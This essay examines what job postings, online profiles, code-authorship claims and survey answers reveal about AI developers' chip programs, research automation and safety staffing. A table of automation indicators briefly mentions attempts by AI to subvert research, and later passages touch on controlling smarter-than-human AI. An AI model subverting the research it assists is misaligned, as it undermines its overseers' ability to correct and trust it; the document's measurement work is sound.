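Neither posting shows how many chips of each kind ByteDance has. Wu and colleagues also found nothing about renting foreign cloud computing, which can give Chinese companies access to chips that American export rules keep out of China. Their best guess is that Chinese developers often use domestic chips to run models but rarely use them for the main training of large models.

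Some job postings also serve as publicity. In one, Z.ai boasts that it trained its image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Chinese chips. The model has 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), and Wu and colleagues think Z.ai's largest models are probably 10 to 100 times bigger. The claim could therefore be true and still reveal little about how Z.ai trains its main models.

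DeepSeek advertised a data center operations job in Inner Mongolia, the region where Huawei has its Horinger campus. A company that only rented cloud computing would hardly need someone there, so DeepSeek probably had equipment in the region or expected to soon. But Inner Mongolia covers almost 1.2 million square kilometers, and the job could be at a small rented hall or a large new campus. The posting is most useful as a lead for searching satellite images and local government notices.

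Two of the companies' postings can be checked against their accounts, and in both cases the hiring locations reflected where the company did business. MiniMax, which earned 73% of its 2025 revenue outside China, had 16 openings in San Francisco and others in ten more places, including London, Tokyo and Mexico City. Z.ai, which earned only 9.8% of its revenue outside China that year, had much less international openings.

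The study's most striking figure, the gap in required experience, depends partly on a counting rule. American developers asked for an average of 5.5 years and Chinese ones for 1.6, but the Chinese average includes many postings that Wu and colleagues counted as zero. Among postings that state a number, the averages are 5.5 and 3.4. This reduces the gap from 3.9 years to 2.1, so nearly half of the original gap comes from the counting rule. The study's notes also describe the rule inconsistently. According to one note, any posting without a stated requirement counts as zero, while another applies this only to student recruitment and leaves out other postings with no stated requirement.

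There is probably still a real difference between the Chinese and US companies. Student recruitment accounts for nearly 20% of the Chinese companies' open engineering roles, and ByteDance has a program for current students and recent graduates. Wu and colleagues note that recruiting this way might break employment law in the United States, so the figures partly reflect local rules and customs. They also describe what companies ask for, which may differ from whom they hire.

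### What makes a posting informative?

A specific tool, place or legal duty is usually the most informative part of a job advertisement. Suppose a company that runs its models on Nvidia chips has a 50% chance of advertising for TensorRT-LLM skills at any given time, and a company without such chips has a 1% chance. Seeing the advertisement then multiplies the odds that the company uses Nvidia chips by 50. But the company might need the same engineer whether it had 5,000 chips or 50,000, so the advertisement would be weak evidence of how many it has.

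Ordinary office jobs can be informative for the same reason. Anthropic's April page lists a "Head of IT SOX" and a job in "Capital Markets & Investor Relations". SOX is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law on financial controls that mainly concerns companies with publicly traded shares. Both jobs suggest that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and by June The Decoder described it as doing so.

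A missing job advertisement is much weaker evidence than a posted one. If a company with a chip program has a 40% chance of listing no chip jobs on a given day, and a company without a chip program never lists them, then finding none shifts the odds against a program by only 2.5 to 1. A developer can recruit privately, as Anthropic may have done with Chan, or buy a company that already has the right people. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that it was buying io, former Apple designer Jony Ive's hardware company.

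Job advertisements can also leave out work done by contractors or a parent company. xAI had 27 open roles for people who produce or label training data, while the other three developers had no dedicated roles. Denain and Hutcheson think the others mostly outsource this work or hire for it less visibly. Google DeepMind's postings contain little about sales because Google's own sales staff sell its models.

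The number of open roles also reveals very little about the size of a team, even leaving aside companies that advertise jobs they don't mean to fill. OpenAI had 15 device openings in March, but about 200 employees were already working on the project in February, according to a report relayed by Ticong (2026) in *OpenAI’s First AI Device Could Be a Smart Speaker*. One listing can cover several jobs. In its advertisement for a "Silicon Engineer", Anthropic (2026) said it was "opening searches" in several fields, including front-end design, verification and physical design. By November the chip team had 15 people, according to a report in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic is using Claude to design its own AI chips* (2026).

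### Counting people from their online profiles

Profiles on professional networking sites such as LinkedIn can reveal some hires that job advertisements miss, because employees who were recruited privately or joined through an acquisition usually list their new employer eventually. Workforce-data firms collect these profiles and sort them by occupation. The data lag because people may take months to update their profiles after changing jobs, and those who have left can still appear as staff. People without an online profile don't appear at all.

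Vague job titles are a further problem at AI developers. Chan's LinkedIn title was "Member of Technical Staff" at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a count based on profiles would have recorded the move between the companies but not its connection to chips. Such titles also make it harder to count safety staff.

*Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), classifies job postings without relying on job titles. It defines AI development jobs as those that require specialized knowledge, skills and abilities and contribute directly to the technical development of AI systems. In practice, a role that clearly contributes counts whatever skills it requires, so a project manager on a model-building team can be included. If the contribution is doubtful, the role counts only if it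 clearly requires technical AI skills. The study excludes a machine learning engineer whose main duty is to build mapping software.

Experts labeled 1,023 postings by these rules. The researchers then wrote more than 60 automatic rules, some using keywords and some using questions to a language model, to label 50,000 more. They used these postings to train a classifier, a program that decides whether a posting is for an AI development job. In a test on 108 hand-labeled postings, it found 43 of the 45 AI development jobs and wrongly included 7 of the 63 others.

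The classifier's accuracy is good for a careers page where AI jobs are common, but it is harder to judge across the whole economy. The classifier marked only 0.8% of American job postings from 2025 as AI development. If it wrongly included 0.4% of all postings, half of the jobs it found would be mistakes. A test on 108 postings is far too small to rule that out.

Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita estimate the number of AI developers by multiplying the number of workers in each occupation by the share of its job postings that are for AI development. About 52% of data scientist postings are for AI development, so 100,000 data scientists would count as 52,000 AI developers. The total for the United States in March 2026 is about 519,000. CSET's older definition, which was based on occupation alone, would give nearly 28 million. The claimed size of an "AI workforce" can therefore vary more than fiftyfold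 depending on the definition.

The calculation assumes that the jobs companies advertise resemble the jobs people already have, which the authors say nobody has tested directly for AI roles. This assumption would be especially risky for a single developer. Sales and related work made up 31% of Anthropic's openings in March, but a company that had just begun to expand its sales force could advertise the same share of sales jobs while employing very few salespeople.

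## Is AI doing as much of the developers' own work as they say?

People also often cite job advertisements to dispute what developers say about AI R&D automation. They ask why Anthropic keeps advertising for engineers if AI writes nearly all of its code. The answer depends on exactly what Anthropic has claimed, and its claims have varied a good deal.

### Seven statements about one company's code

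In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. The table lists this prediction and six later statements. The three from 2025 appear in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an analysis by the AI safety organization Redwood Research. Nolan (2026) reported the three from January 2026 in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, and the last comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

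| Date | Speaker | Share written by AI | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Amodei | 90% within three to six months | "The code", with no further definition |
| September 2025 | Amodei | "70, 80, 90%" | Code written at Anthropic |
| October 2025 | Amodei | 90% | First "within Anthropic", then "on many teams" |
| January 2026 | Boris Cherny, head of Claude Code | 100% | Cherny's own code |
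| January 2026 | Boris Cherny | "Pretty much 100%" | The rest of Anthropic |
| January 2026 | Anthropic spokesperson | 70 to 90% | The whole company |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | More than 80% | Lines merged into production code |

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding tool. Merged code is code that engineers have added to the shared codebase. The pseudonymous OpenAI researcher roon also claimed 100% in January, again only for roon's own code.

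Much of the variation comes from what counts as code. Suppose a team merges 1,000 lines, half of them written by AI, and AI also writes 4,000 lines of scripts that the team runs once and deletes. AI has written 50% of the merged code but 90% of all the code. According to a footnote from Anthropic, its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code, while the figure of more than 80% covers only merged lines.

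The AI-written share of a company's code also depends on how much each engineer merges. If nine engineers each merge 100 lines, half of them written by AI, and a tenth engineer merges 1,000 lines, all written by AI, the team's share is 76%, even though nine of the ten still write half their code themselves. Cherny reported submitting 49 sets of changes in two days, and a few people like that could raise a company's average considerably.

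"Written by" is the vaguest part of the claim, because a line can count as Claude's whether Claude planned the change or an engineer specified every detail. In February 2026 Cherny was still checking Claude's code, and told Fortune (2026) that engineers have to make sure it is correct and safe.

Outsiders cannot repeat Anthropic's count because most of the code is private, but they can examine public code. Nolan cites a study in *Science* that found AI had written about 29% of recent American functions in the programming language Python on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early 2026 Google put the share of its own new code written by AI at 50%. Neither figure contradicts Anthropic's, since a company that makes a coding tool will probably use it more than most companies do.

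### How Redwood Research checked the 90% claim

Redwood Research generously treated Amodei's prediction as a claim about Anthropic alone, though he hadn't limited it to one company. It relied on Amodei's interviews, an Anthropic employee's remark at a conference, and private conversations with other employees. Redwood concluded in the fall of 2025 that AI was writing about 90% of merged code on a minority of teams, but more like 50% across the company. Including every throwaway script might have brought the company-wide share close to 90%, but Redwood doubted that most listeners understood Amodei that way.

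Anyone can look up the interviews. The estimate of 50% is harder to check, because it seems to depend largely on the private conversations.

Redwood put little trust in Amodei's off-the-cuff remarks, even on a fairly simple question like this one, because he had an interest in appearing to have been right. It was willing to believe precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, the documents a developer publishes about a new model, because a company has more ways to catch errors there. It asked Anthropic to publish the percentage in such a document and explain how it was measured.

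The 2026 figure partly meets that request, since it comes with a definition and a list of known flaws. But Anthropic had a new reason to look impressive when it published the figure in an online article on June 4, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*.

By Anthropic's own numbers, Amodei's prediction was right about the direction but too early. Claude's share of merged code was in the low single digits before February 2025. The latest date he predicted for reaching 90% was September 2025, but four months after that, 90% was only the top of the spokesperson's range. Redwood had expected the threshold to be reached between December 2025 and June 2026, which fits the later figures better.

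Another of Anthropic's figures suggests that the true share in 2026 was higher than 80%. The company says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the remaining 20% would be 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 times everything that an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers who mostly direct Claude are unlikely to have typed more code than before. For handwritten code to have fallen, the rest would have to be more than 87.5% of the total. A likely explanation, given in Anthropic's footnote, is that its tracking misses some of Claude's work and that some of the lines not credited to Claude came from other automatic tools.

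### From lines of code to speed

A company could have AI write 90% of its code and still not work much faster. Redwood guessed that engineers at that level would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Anthropic calls the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In March 2026 it polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because earlier research found that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

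A gain in one kind of work also has a limited effect on the whole. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ k)

Here *s* is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and *k* is how many times faster that part becomes. If AI makes 60% of the work four times faster, the overall speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.15), or about 1.8. If it makes only 20% of the work four times faster, the overall speed-up is about 1.2. Anthropic reports that review is already a limit, because its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it.

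Choosing what to work on may be another limit. Anthropic had its models suggest a next step at 129 moments when one of its researchers had pursued an unhelpful direction. Another copy of Claude, acting as judge, rated the suggestion from Anthropic's best model in April 2026 better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. These results are consistent with the company's statement that people still set the direction of research.

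### Do engineering vacancies refute the claim?

Trackers of job advertisements recorded a rise of about 170 to 190% in Anthropic's openings between January 2025 and early 2026. In February 2026 someone on X asked why Anthropic needed engineers if Claude wrote most of its code, according to ITPro's *Claude Code creator Boris Cherny says software engineers are more important*. Cherny replied that "Someone has to prompt the Claudes", and that people also had to talk to customers, coordinate with other teams and decide what to build (Willison, 2026).

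Cherny has an obvious interest in defending the claim, but the reply is sound. Writing code is only part of an engineer's job, and a growing company has more work to do:

engineers needed = total work ÷ work per engineer

If a company's engineering work grows tenfold and AI makes each engineer four times as productive, the company still needs two and a half times as many engineers. An observer who saw only its job vacancies could not tell it from a company whose work had grown two and a half times and whose AI tools were useless. Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in the first months of 2026, so its engineering work has plausibly grown a lot too.

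AI may increase the demand for engineers for a while. Chan and colleagues point out that people become more valuable when AI multiplies what each of them can do, as long as some necessary tasks still need a person. The number of researchers could therefore rise until AI can do nearly everything, and then fall.

Rising vacancies are therefore very weak evidence against the claim. Suppose a company growing this fast has an 80% chance of advertising many more jobs if AI writes most of its code, and a 95% chance if it doesn't. If the odds in favor of the claim were 2 to 1 beforehand, seeing the advertisements would lower them only to about 1.7 to 1.

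Output per engineer would be a better test, if outsiders could measure it. Lines of code are a poor measure of output, and outsiders can't see most of them. Revenue per engineer is easier to estimate, from company accounts and online profiles. It would rise if AI were doing much of the work, but also if the company raised its prices or found more customers for the same model, so a high figure would be only moderate evidence for the claim. If revenue per engineer stayed flat for years while the company said each engineer was doing the work of four, there would be good reason to doubt the claim.

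The mix of junior and senior jobs may be more informative, because AI should replace well-defined tasks first. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report from Georgetown's CSET, suggests watching for a company that lays off junior research engineers while hiring research scientists. In March 2026, American developers asked for an average of 5.5 years' experience, which observers can use as a baseline for measuring such a change. Cherny says the Claude Code team now hires mostly generalists, because the model can supply specialist details. Entry-level software openings have fallen across the industry as the use of AI has grown, but Nolan cautions that the fall may have other causes.

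### OpenAI's research intern

Forecasts about automation can be checked if they have a date and a definition. In January 2026, Amodei said that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. In February, Cherny predicted that many other companies would have Claude write all their code by the end of the year. Both periods are nearly over, but "might" and "many" are so imprecise that it will be hard to tell whether either prediction failed.

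OpenAI's goal had a clearer date. In an October 2025 livestream, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. The wording comes from Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). "Plausible" is a weak commitment, but OpenAI later treated the intern as a goal it had set itself.

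On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of creating an automated research intern (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says this is true "according to our measurements". It defines the intern as an AI system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take an experienced researcher a few days.

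The definition may have become easier to meet. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, discussed the goal with *MIT Technology Review* in March 2026. A summary of the resulting article, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, describes an intern that could handle tasks of a few days "independently". By September the intern was working under human direction. But "independently" may be the journalist's or the summarizer's word, and a human intern also has a supervisor, so this is only weak evidence that OpenAI relaxed the definition.

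OpenAI's published evidence is mostly about how much its staff use AI. By mid-August, the median member of its research organization was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices. Agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each person at work. This figure includes all running time, even time spent on failed experiments.

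OpenAI also reports that agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, including on longer tasks. But people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. This is a modest record for a system that is supposed to handle tasks lasting days.

The number of experiments per researcher also reached a new high in August, but OpenAI acknowledges that it had much more compute by then. A drop in requests for help may be better evidence. Researchers were asking fewer questions in an internal help channel, and one team had stopped holding sessions for troubleshooting experiments because so few people came. Researchers would probably not ask colleagues for help less often if the agents were not answering their questions.

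Gear Live (2026) complained, fairly, that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and graded itself. Still, OpenAI could have left out the interventions and the lack of planning if it wanted only to impress people, so their inclusion makes the rest of its article somewhat more credible. OpenAI probably met the September definition, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it met the one from March.

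### Which indicators can outsiders observe?

Two groups of researchers have proposed more systematic ways of measuring automation. Toner and colleagues drew theirs from a July 2025 workshop with people from AI companies, government and universities. Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics. The table combines the main measures from both groups and marks which ones outsiders can observe.

| Indicator | Proposed by | Can outsiders observe it? |
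|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests of AI engineering and research | Both | Yes, for released models |
| Length of the tasks AI can complete | Both | Yes, for released models |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance | Both | Roughly, if they can estimate the compute |
| Number of researchers and hiring patterns | Both | Partly, from profiles and job advertisements |
| Spending on compute compared with staff | Both | Partly, from company accounts |
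| Compute used for internal work compared with customers | Chan and colleagues | Only rough estimates from spending |
| Researchers' own impressions | Both | Partly, from interviews and published surveys |
| Gap between the best internal and public models | Toner and colleagues | Only if the developer discloses it |
| Size and difficulty of the tasks staff give to AI | Toner and colleagues | Only if the developer discloses it |
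| How researchers spend their time | Chan and colleagues | No |
| AI's role in major decisions, and what it may do without approval | Chan and colleagues | No |
| Defects in AI's work, and attempts by AI to subvert research | Chan and colleagues | Only if the developer discloses them |

Chan and colleagues suggest that outsiders start with the number of researchers and the uses of compute. The number of researchers is hard to interpret because it can rise or fall as automation increases, and Toner and colleagues warn that AI could sideline employees before hiring patterns change. A shift in compute from customers to internal use would be better evidence of automation, but public estimates are too coarse to show what developers use their internal compute for.

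The most direct evidence would be which tasks staff hand over to AI and how often people have to step in. OpenAI and Anthropic have published some of this, but they choose what to release and when. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic has reported on its staff's productivity, AI's role in development and people's ability to intervene, but has not proposed a level at which any of these metrics would trigger limits.

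Forecasters have tried to use some of these numbers to predict AI progress. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer to start from how much AI speeds up a developer's software engineers. They subtract one from the speed-up, estimate how fast the remainder doubles, and extend the trend, so a speed-up of 1.5 would become 2, then 3, then 5. They stop when it reaches the level they expect from an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers. Their other new method uses revenue, which outsiders can follow more easily but which is less directly related to research.

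More data may not settle the argument about where this leads. Toner and colleagues found that people who expected rapid progress and people who expected a plateau could both explain away contrary evidence. When AI cannot do a task, those who expect a plateau see a lasting bottleneck, while the others see the next thing that AI will learn.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

In the fall of 2026, reports on two developers reached different conclusions. Google DeepMind said in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organizational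 investment.

In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had unusually deep access to Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI itself contributed a 1.7-times speed-up.

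That number follows if the 80% applies to the exponent, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.7. The same calculation gives 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range and 2.4 at the top. A speed-up of 1.2 would be easy to miss in a company's internal index, so at the low end Anthropic's experience might hardly differ from Google DeepMind's, though at 1.7 there would be a real difference.

Lifland and colleagues responded by sharply shortening their forecasts. All of them now expect an AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Previously, even the member of the group who expected it soonest saw only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. This is a large change to base mostly on one estimate with such a wide range, and they say they published quickly and may have made modeling errors.

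Redwood Research doubted Amodei's 90% claim, but it also expects faster automation. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, it later raised its estimate of the chance of full AI R&D automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a bit below 30%.

Anthropic says in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The filing is better evidence than an interview because of the legal risk, although "may" makes the claim hard to prove false. The threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI was contributing much, with AI rather than extra compute as a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation, reads the METR report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

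In November, Anthropic also delayed training its next model over concerns about safety and self-improvement, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), which summarizes a report by Ars Technica. A delay makes a company lose ground to its rivals, so this is some evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe what they say about automation. But they could also have had other safety reasons for waiting.

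Google DeepMind and Anthropic could both be right. AI may have sped up a larger share of the work at Anthropic, or Google may have bottlenecks elsewhere. Under Amdahl's law, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits the overall gain, so two companies where AI writes most of the code could have speed-ups of 1.2 and 1.8. The measurements also differ, since Google used its own index while METR estimated the pace of progress from outside. Chan and colleagues warn that a developer might understate automation for fear of government intervention, but Anthropic also had a reason to overstate it because it was about to sell shares.

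Google's position also became less clear within weeks. The News International reported that, in an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build its successors) a major factor in the company's recent gains. Google may have sped up since October, or Kavukcuoglu may have been less precise than the earlier report. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing how Google's internal index has changed since then.

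## How many people work on safety?

Developers say much less about the size of their safety staff than about how much code their models write, so most figures in circulation come from outsiders. The best known is from a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), which suggested that everyone working to make AI safe could fit on one transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees, so safety staff made up about 3.4%. Olson called the staffing figures "a rough estimate".

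Mentat gives roughly 200 for OpenAI and two or three for xAI. If both figures are part of the 373, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 170 between them. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees at the time, according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), an anonymous and strongly opinionated commentary. That would mean about 4.4% of OpenAI's employees worked on safety, compared with about 2.7% at the other three companies combined.

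These percentages are less reliable than they look. Mentat notes that the counting method is undisclosed and that the column doesn't define a safety role, so nobody can repeat the count. The total number of employees is also uncertain. An earlier Olson column, quoted in englundmacro's *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (2026), gives roughly 2,000 for February, but Intelligibberish gives about 1,500 for March. If 80 employees worked on safety, the share would be 4% of the first total or 5.3% of the second.

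The share of employees working on safety can also fall without anyone leaving. OpenAI reportedly planned to have 8,000 employees by the end of 2026. If it still had 200 safety staff, their share would drop from 4.4% to 2.5%. It would need about 355 to keep the share at 4.4%.

### Fifteen people or two hundred?

A few months before the Bloomberg column, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gave a much lower number for OpenAI. It estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 15 people working full-time on technical safety, compared with 40 at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind.

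McAleese looked at each organization's team page, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what he calls an intuitive guess. He included teams that work full-time on technical AI safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He listed ten more people at OpenAI separately, under governance.

Readers of the post thought some of the numbers were too low. One estimated that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. Another noticed that McAleese kept revising his estimates for past years upward, and inferred that he might be missing a third to a half of the people in the field. McAleese agreed that he could be underestimating the headcounts at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which had been growing quickly.

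Undercounting could explain most of the difference for those two companies. Doubling McAleese's combined count of 70 (40 plus 30) and adding a year of growth at the 21% he found for the whole field gives about 170, the same as the remainder in Olson's count. But the same adjustments raise OpenAI's 15 only to about 36. OpenAI may have hired many safety researchers over that period, but most of the gap is more likely due to a different definition. OpenAI has a large department called Safety Systems, and counting everyone in it would give a far higher number than counting only researchers.

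The table shows how the definition of safety work changes the number of people counted at an invented company of 4,500. Each row adds one more group to the rows above it.

| Who counts as safety staff | Number of people | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers studying how to keep models under human control | 50 | 1.1% |
| Plus people who test models for dangerous abilities and build safeguards | 150 | 3.3% |
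| Plus abuse prevention, such as finding and banning fraudsters | 300 | 6.7% |
| Plus security staff | 420 | 9.3% |
| Plus policy staff | 480 | 10.7% |

The company could truthfully report 1% or almost 11%, depending on the definition, and several of these definitions are defensible. Abuse prevention stops harm that is happening now, and security staff keep thieves from copying a dangerous model. But a bank also employs people to stop fraud and guard its computers, so a broad count is weak evidence of whether an AI developer is preparing for risks specific to AI. The first two rows are more useful for judging that.

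Counting only full-time staff, on the other hand, understates the amount of safety work. If 1,000 engineers each spend 5% of their time on safety, they do as much safety work as 50 full-time people, but the count includes none of them. McAleese acknowledges this weakness. A developer can also change the total by relabelling jobs.

By either estimate, 15 safety researchers or 200 safety staff, only a small minority of OpenAI's employees worked on safety. Either number would be enough to dispute a claim that, for example, a fifth of the company worked full-time on technical safety, but neither is precise enough to show whether the true share was 2% or 4%.

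### What the companies answered when asked

Another way to find out is to ask the developers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, sent nine of them a survey on April 20, 2026, about a month after the Bloomberg column. The survey was meant to gather evidence for the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade the companies on 37 indicators.

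One question asked for the name, purpose and approximate size of every team focused mainly on technical safety research. It was well designed for counting safety staff, since companies were to count technical staff in full-time equivalents, include each person only once, and separate immediate product safety from longer-term research.

Only Z.ai gave a headcount, "10+". Its team works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting around a model's restrictions, so the figure mostly covers work that McAleese would have left out. OpenAI named two leaders and eight subteams or projects, including interpretability and oversight of AI agents. Anthropic listed four areas "and more", and Meta listed its teams. The published answers to this question include none from Google DeepMind.

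OpenAI and Anthropic know roughly how many people are on their safety teams. Their silence is weak evidence that the numbers are unflattering, because a company with an impressive number would have good reason to publish it. But they may also have wanted to avoid helping rivals' recruiters or starting an argument about who counts as working on safety.

Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not return the survey, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported. In December 2025, five leading companies answered for the first time, according to Cumming's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025). Five companies also answered in 2026, but xAI, which had taken part before, was not one of them.

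The Future of Life Institute's index found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. This fits the report of two or three people working on safety there, but it isn't strong confirmation, because a company that publishes little and ignores surveys would leave little evidence of a larger team either.

Asking did produce some information that outsiders could hardly have found otherwise. OpenAI disclosed that many of its own teams were using its latest model before outside testers had finished their safety tests. It also said that it had no written policy requiring it to notify the authorities if tests showed that a model was unacceptably risky. These answers are fairly credible because they make OpenAI look worse.

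Answers that flatter the company giving them deserve less trust. Google DeepMind reported that it had fully implemented its safety framework, which sets out how it will manage dangerous abilities, while OpenAI said its own implementation was still in progress. The two companies may have judged themselves by different standards, so these answers don't establish that Google DeepMind is further ahead. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are true.

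The grades are expert opinions based on published material and the survey. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 (a C+) on a scale where a B is worth 3. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. A good grade doesn't show that many people work on safety, since reviewers could reward a company for detailed documents that a handful of people wrote.

### Safety's share of published research

Publications are easier to count than people. For *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke collected the titles of 59 posts on OpenAI's research blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index. A language model used each title to estimate the probabilities that the work was about safety, improving what models can do, or something else. Finke counted a publication as safety work if its safety probability rounded up to one, then fitted a curve for each company to show how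 the share of safety work had changed.

The share seemed to be rising at OpenAI and, slightly, at Google DeepMind. The most robust trend in the data was a decline at Anthropic. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023. The three companies' error ranges overlapped or nearly did, so the study gives little basis for ranking them.

A reader soon pointed out that Finke's program had not searched Anthropic's separate alignment blog, the only place where many of the company's safety articles appear. (Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend.) Suppose Anthropic's main page had 30 posts in a year, ten of them about safety, and the alignment blog had another 20, all about safety. Safety's share of posts would be 33% without the blog and 60% with it. If Anthropic moved more of its safety writing to the blog over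 time, the share on the main page would fall even if the company was doing more safety research. Finke accepted the correction and planned a second version.

The Future of Life Institute publishes counts of safety papers, which can help estimate how many people work on safety. Its list covers research relevant to extreme risks and leaves out work on making models more capable. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, compiled the entries up to July 2025, and the institute added the later ones.

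| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The institute found no such papers from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Anthropic's output of safety papers nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, which makes it hard to argue that the company was losing interest in the subject. Safety's share of its publications could still have fallen if its output on other subjects grew faster. Finke suggests this could have happened because the teams behind products such as Claude Code had become more vocal.

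Another reader of Finke's study pointed out that developers rarely publish research that improves their most advanced models, because competitors would use it, but are often willing to publish safety work. If a company had 100 research projects, 20 of them on safety, and published 15 of the safety projects and 15 of the others, safety would make up half of its publications but only a fifth of its research. Better data collection can't fix this distortion. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to its Gemini models, which has the opposite effect of making safety look like a smaller part of its work.

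Finke replied that successful research would probably come out after about six months. The objection seems stronger than this reply, at least for the methods that give a company its lead. The share of publications is therefore a poor guide to the share of effort, and could be too high or too low. A company's own trend over several years is somewhat more informative, provided the company hasn't changed what it tends to publish and where.

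McAleese used published work to help estimate the number of researchers, so paper counts are only a partial check on those estimates. By McAleese's figures, the three largest developers each produced between 0.3 and 0.6 safety papers per researcher in 2025, but some of that similarity comes from the method.

### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

Safety research on large models requires computing power as well as people. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than humans. It promised to give the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over the following four years.

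The promise has at least two readings. The team might have expected a fifth of those chips for all four years, or only a fifth of one year's computing capacity spread over the four, an average of 5% a year. The promise also covered only compute "secured to date", so the amount was fixed in 2023. If OpenAI had secured the equivalent of 100,000 H100s by then (an invented figure), the team would have been due 20,000, about 2% of what Epoch AI now estimates for the Abilene site alone. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise in full while giving the team a tiny part of its later compute.

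By most accounts, OpenAI didn't give its Superalignment team the 20% of compute it had promised. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never come close to receiving that share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The sources were anonymous, but Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said publicly when he left that it had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, less than a year into its planned four years. Leike went to Anthropic, and a later Fortune article (2024) noted that other leaders had already made the same move.

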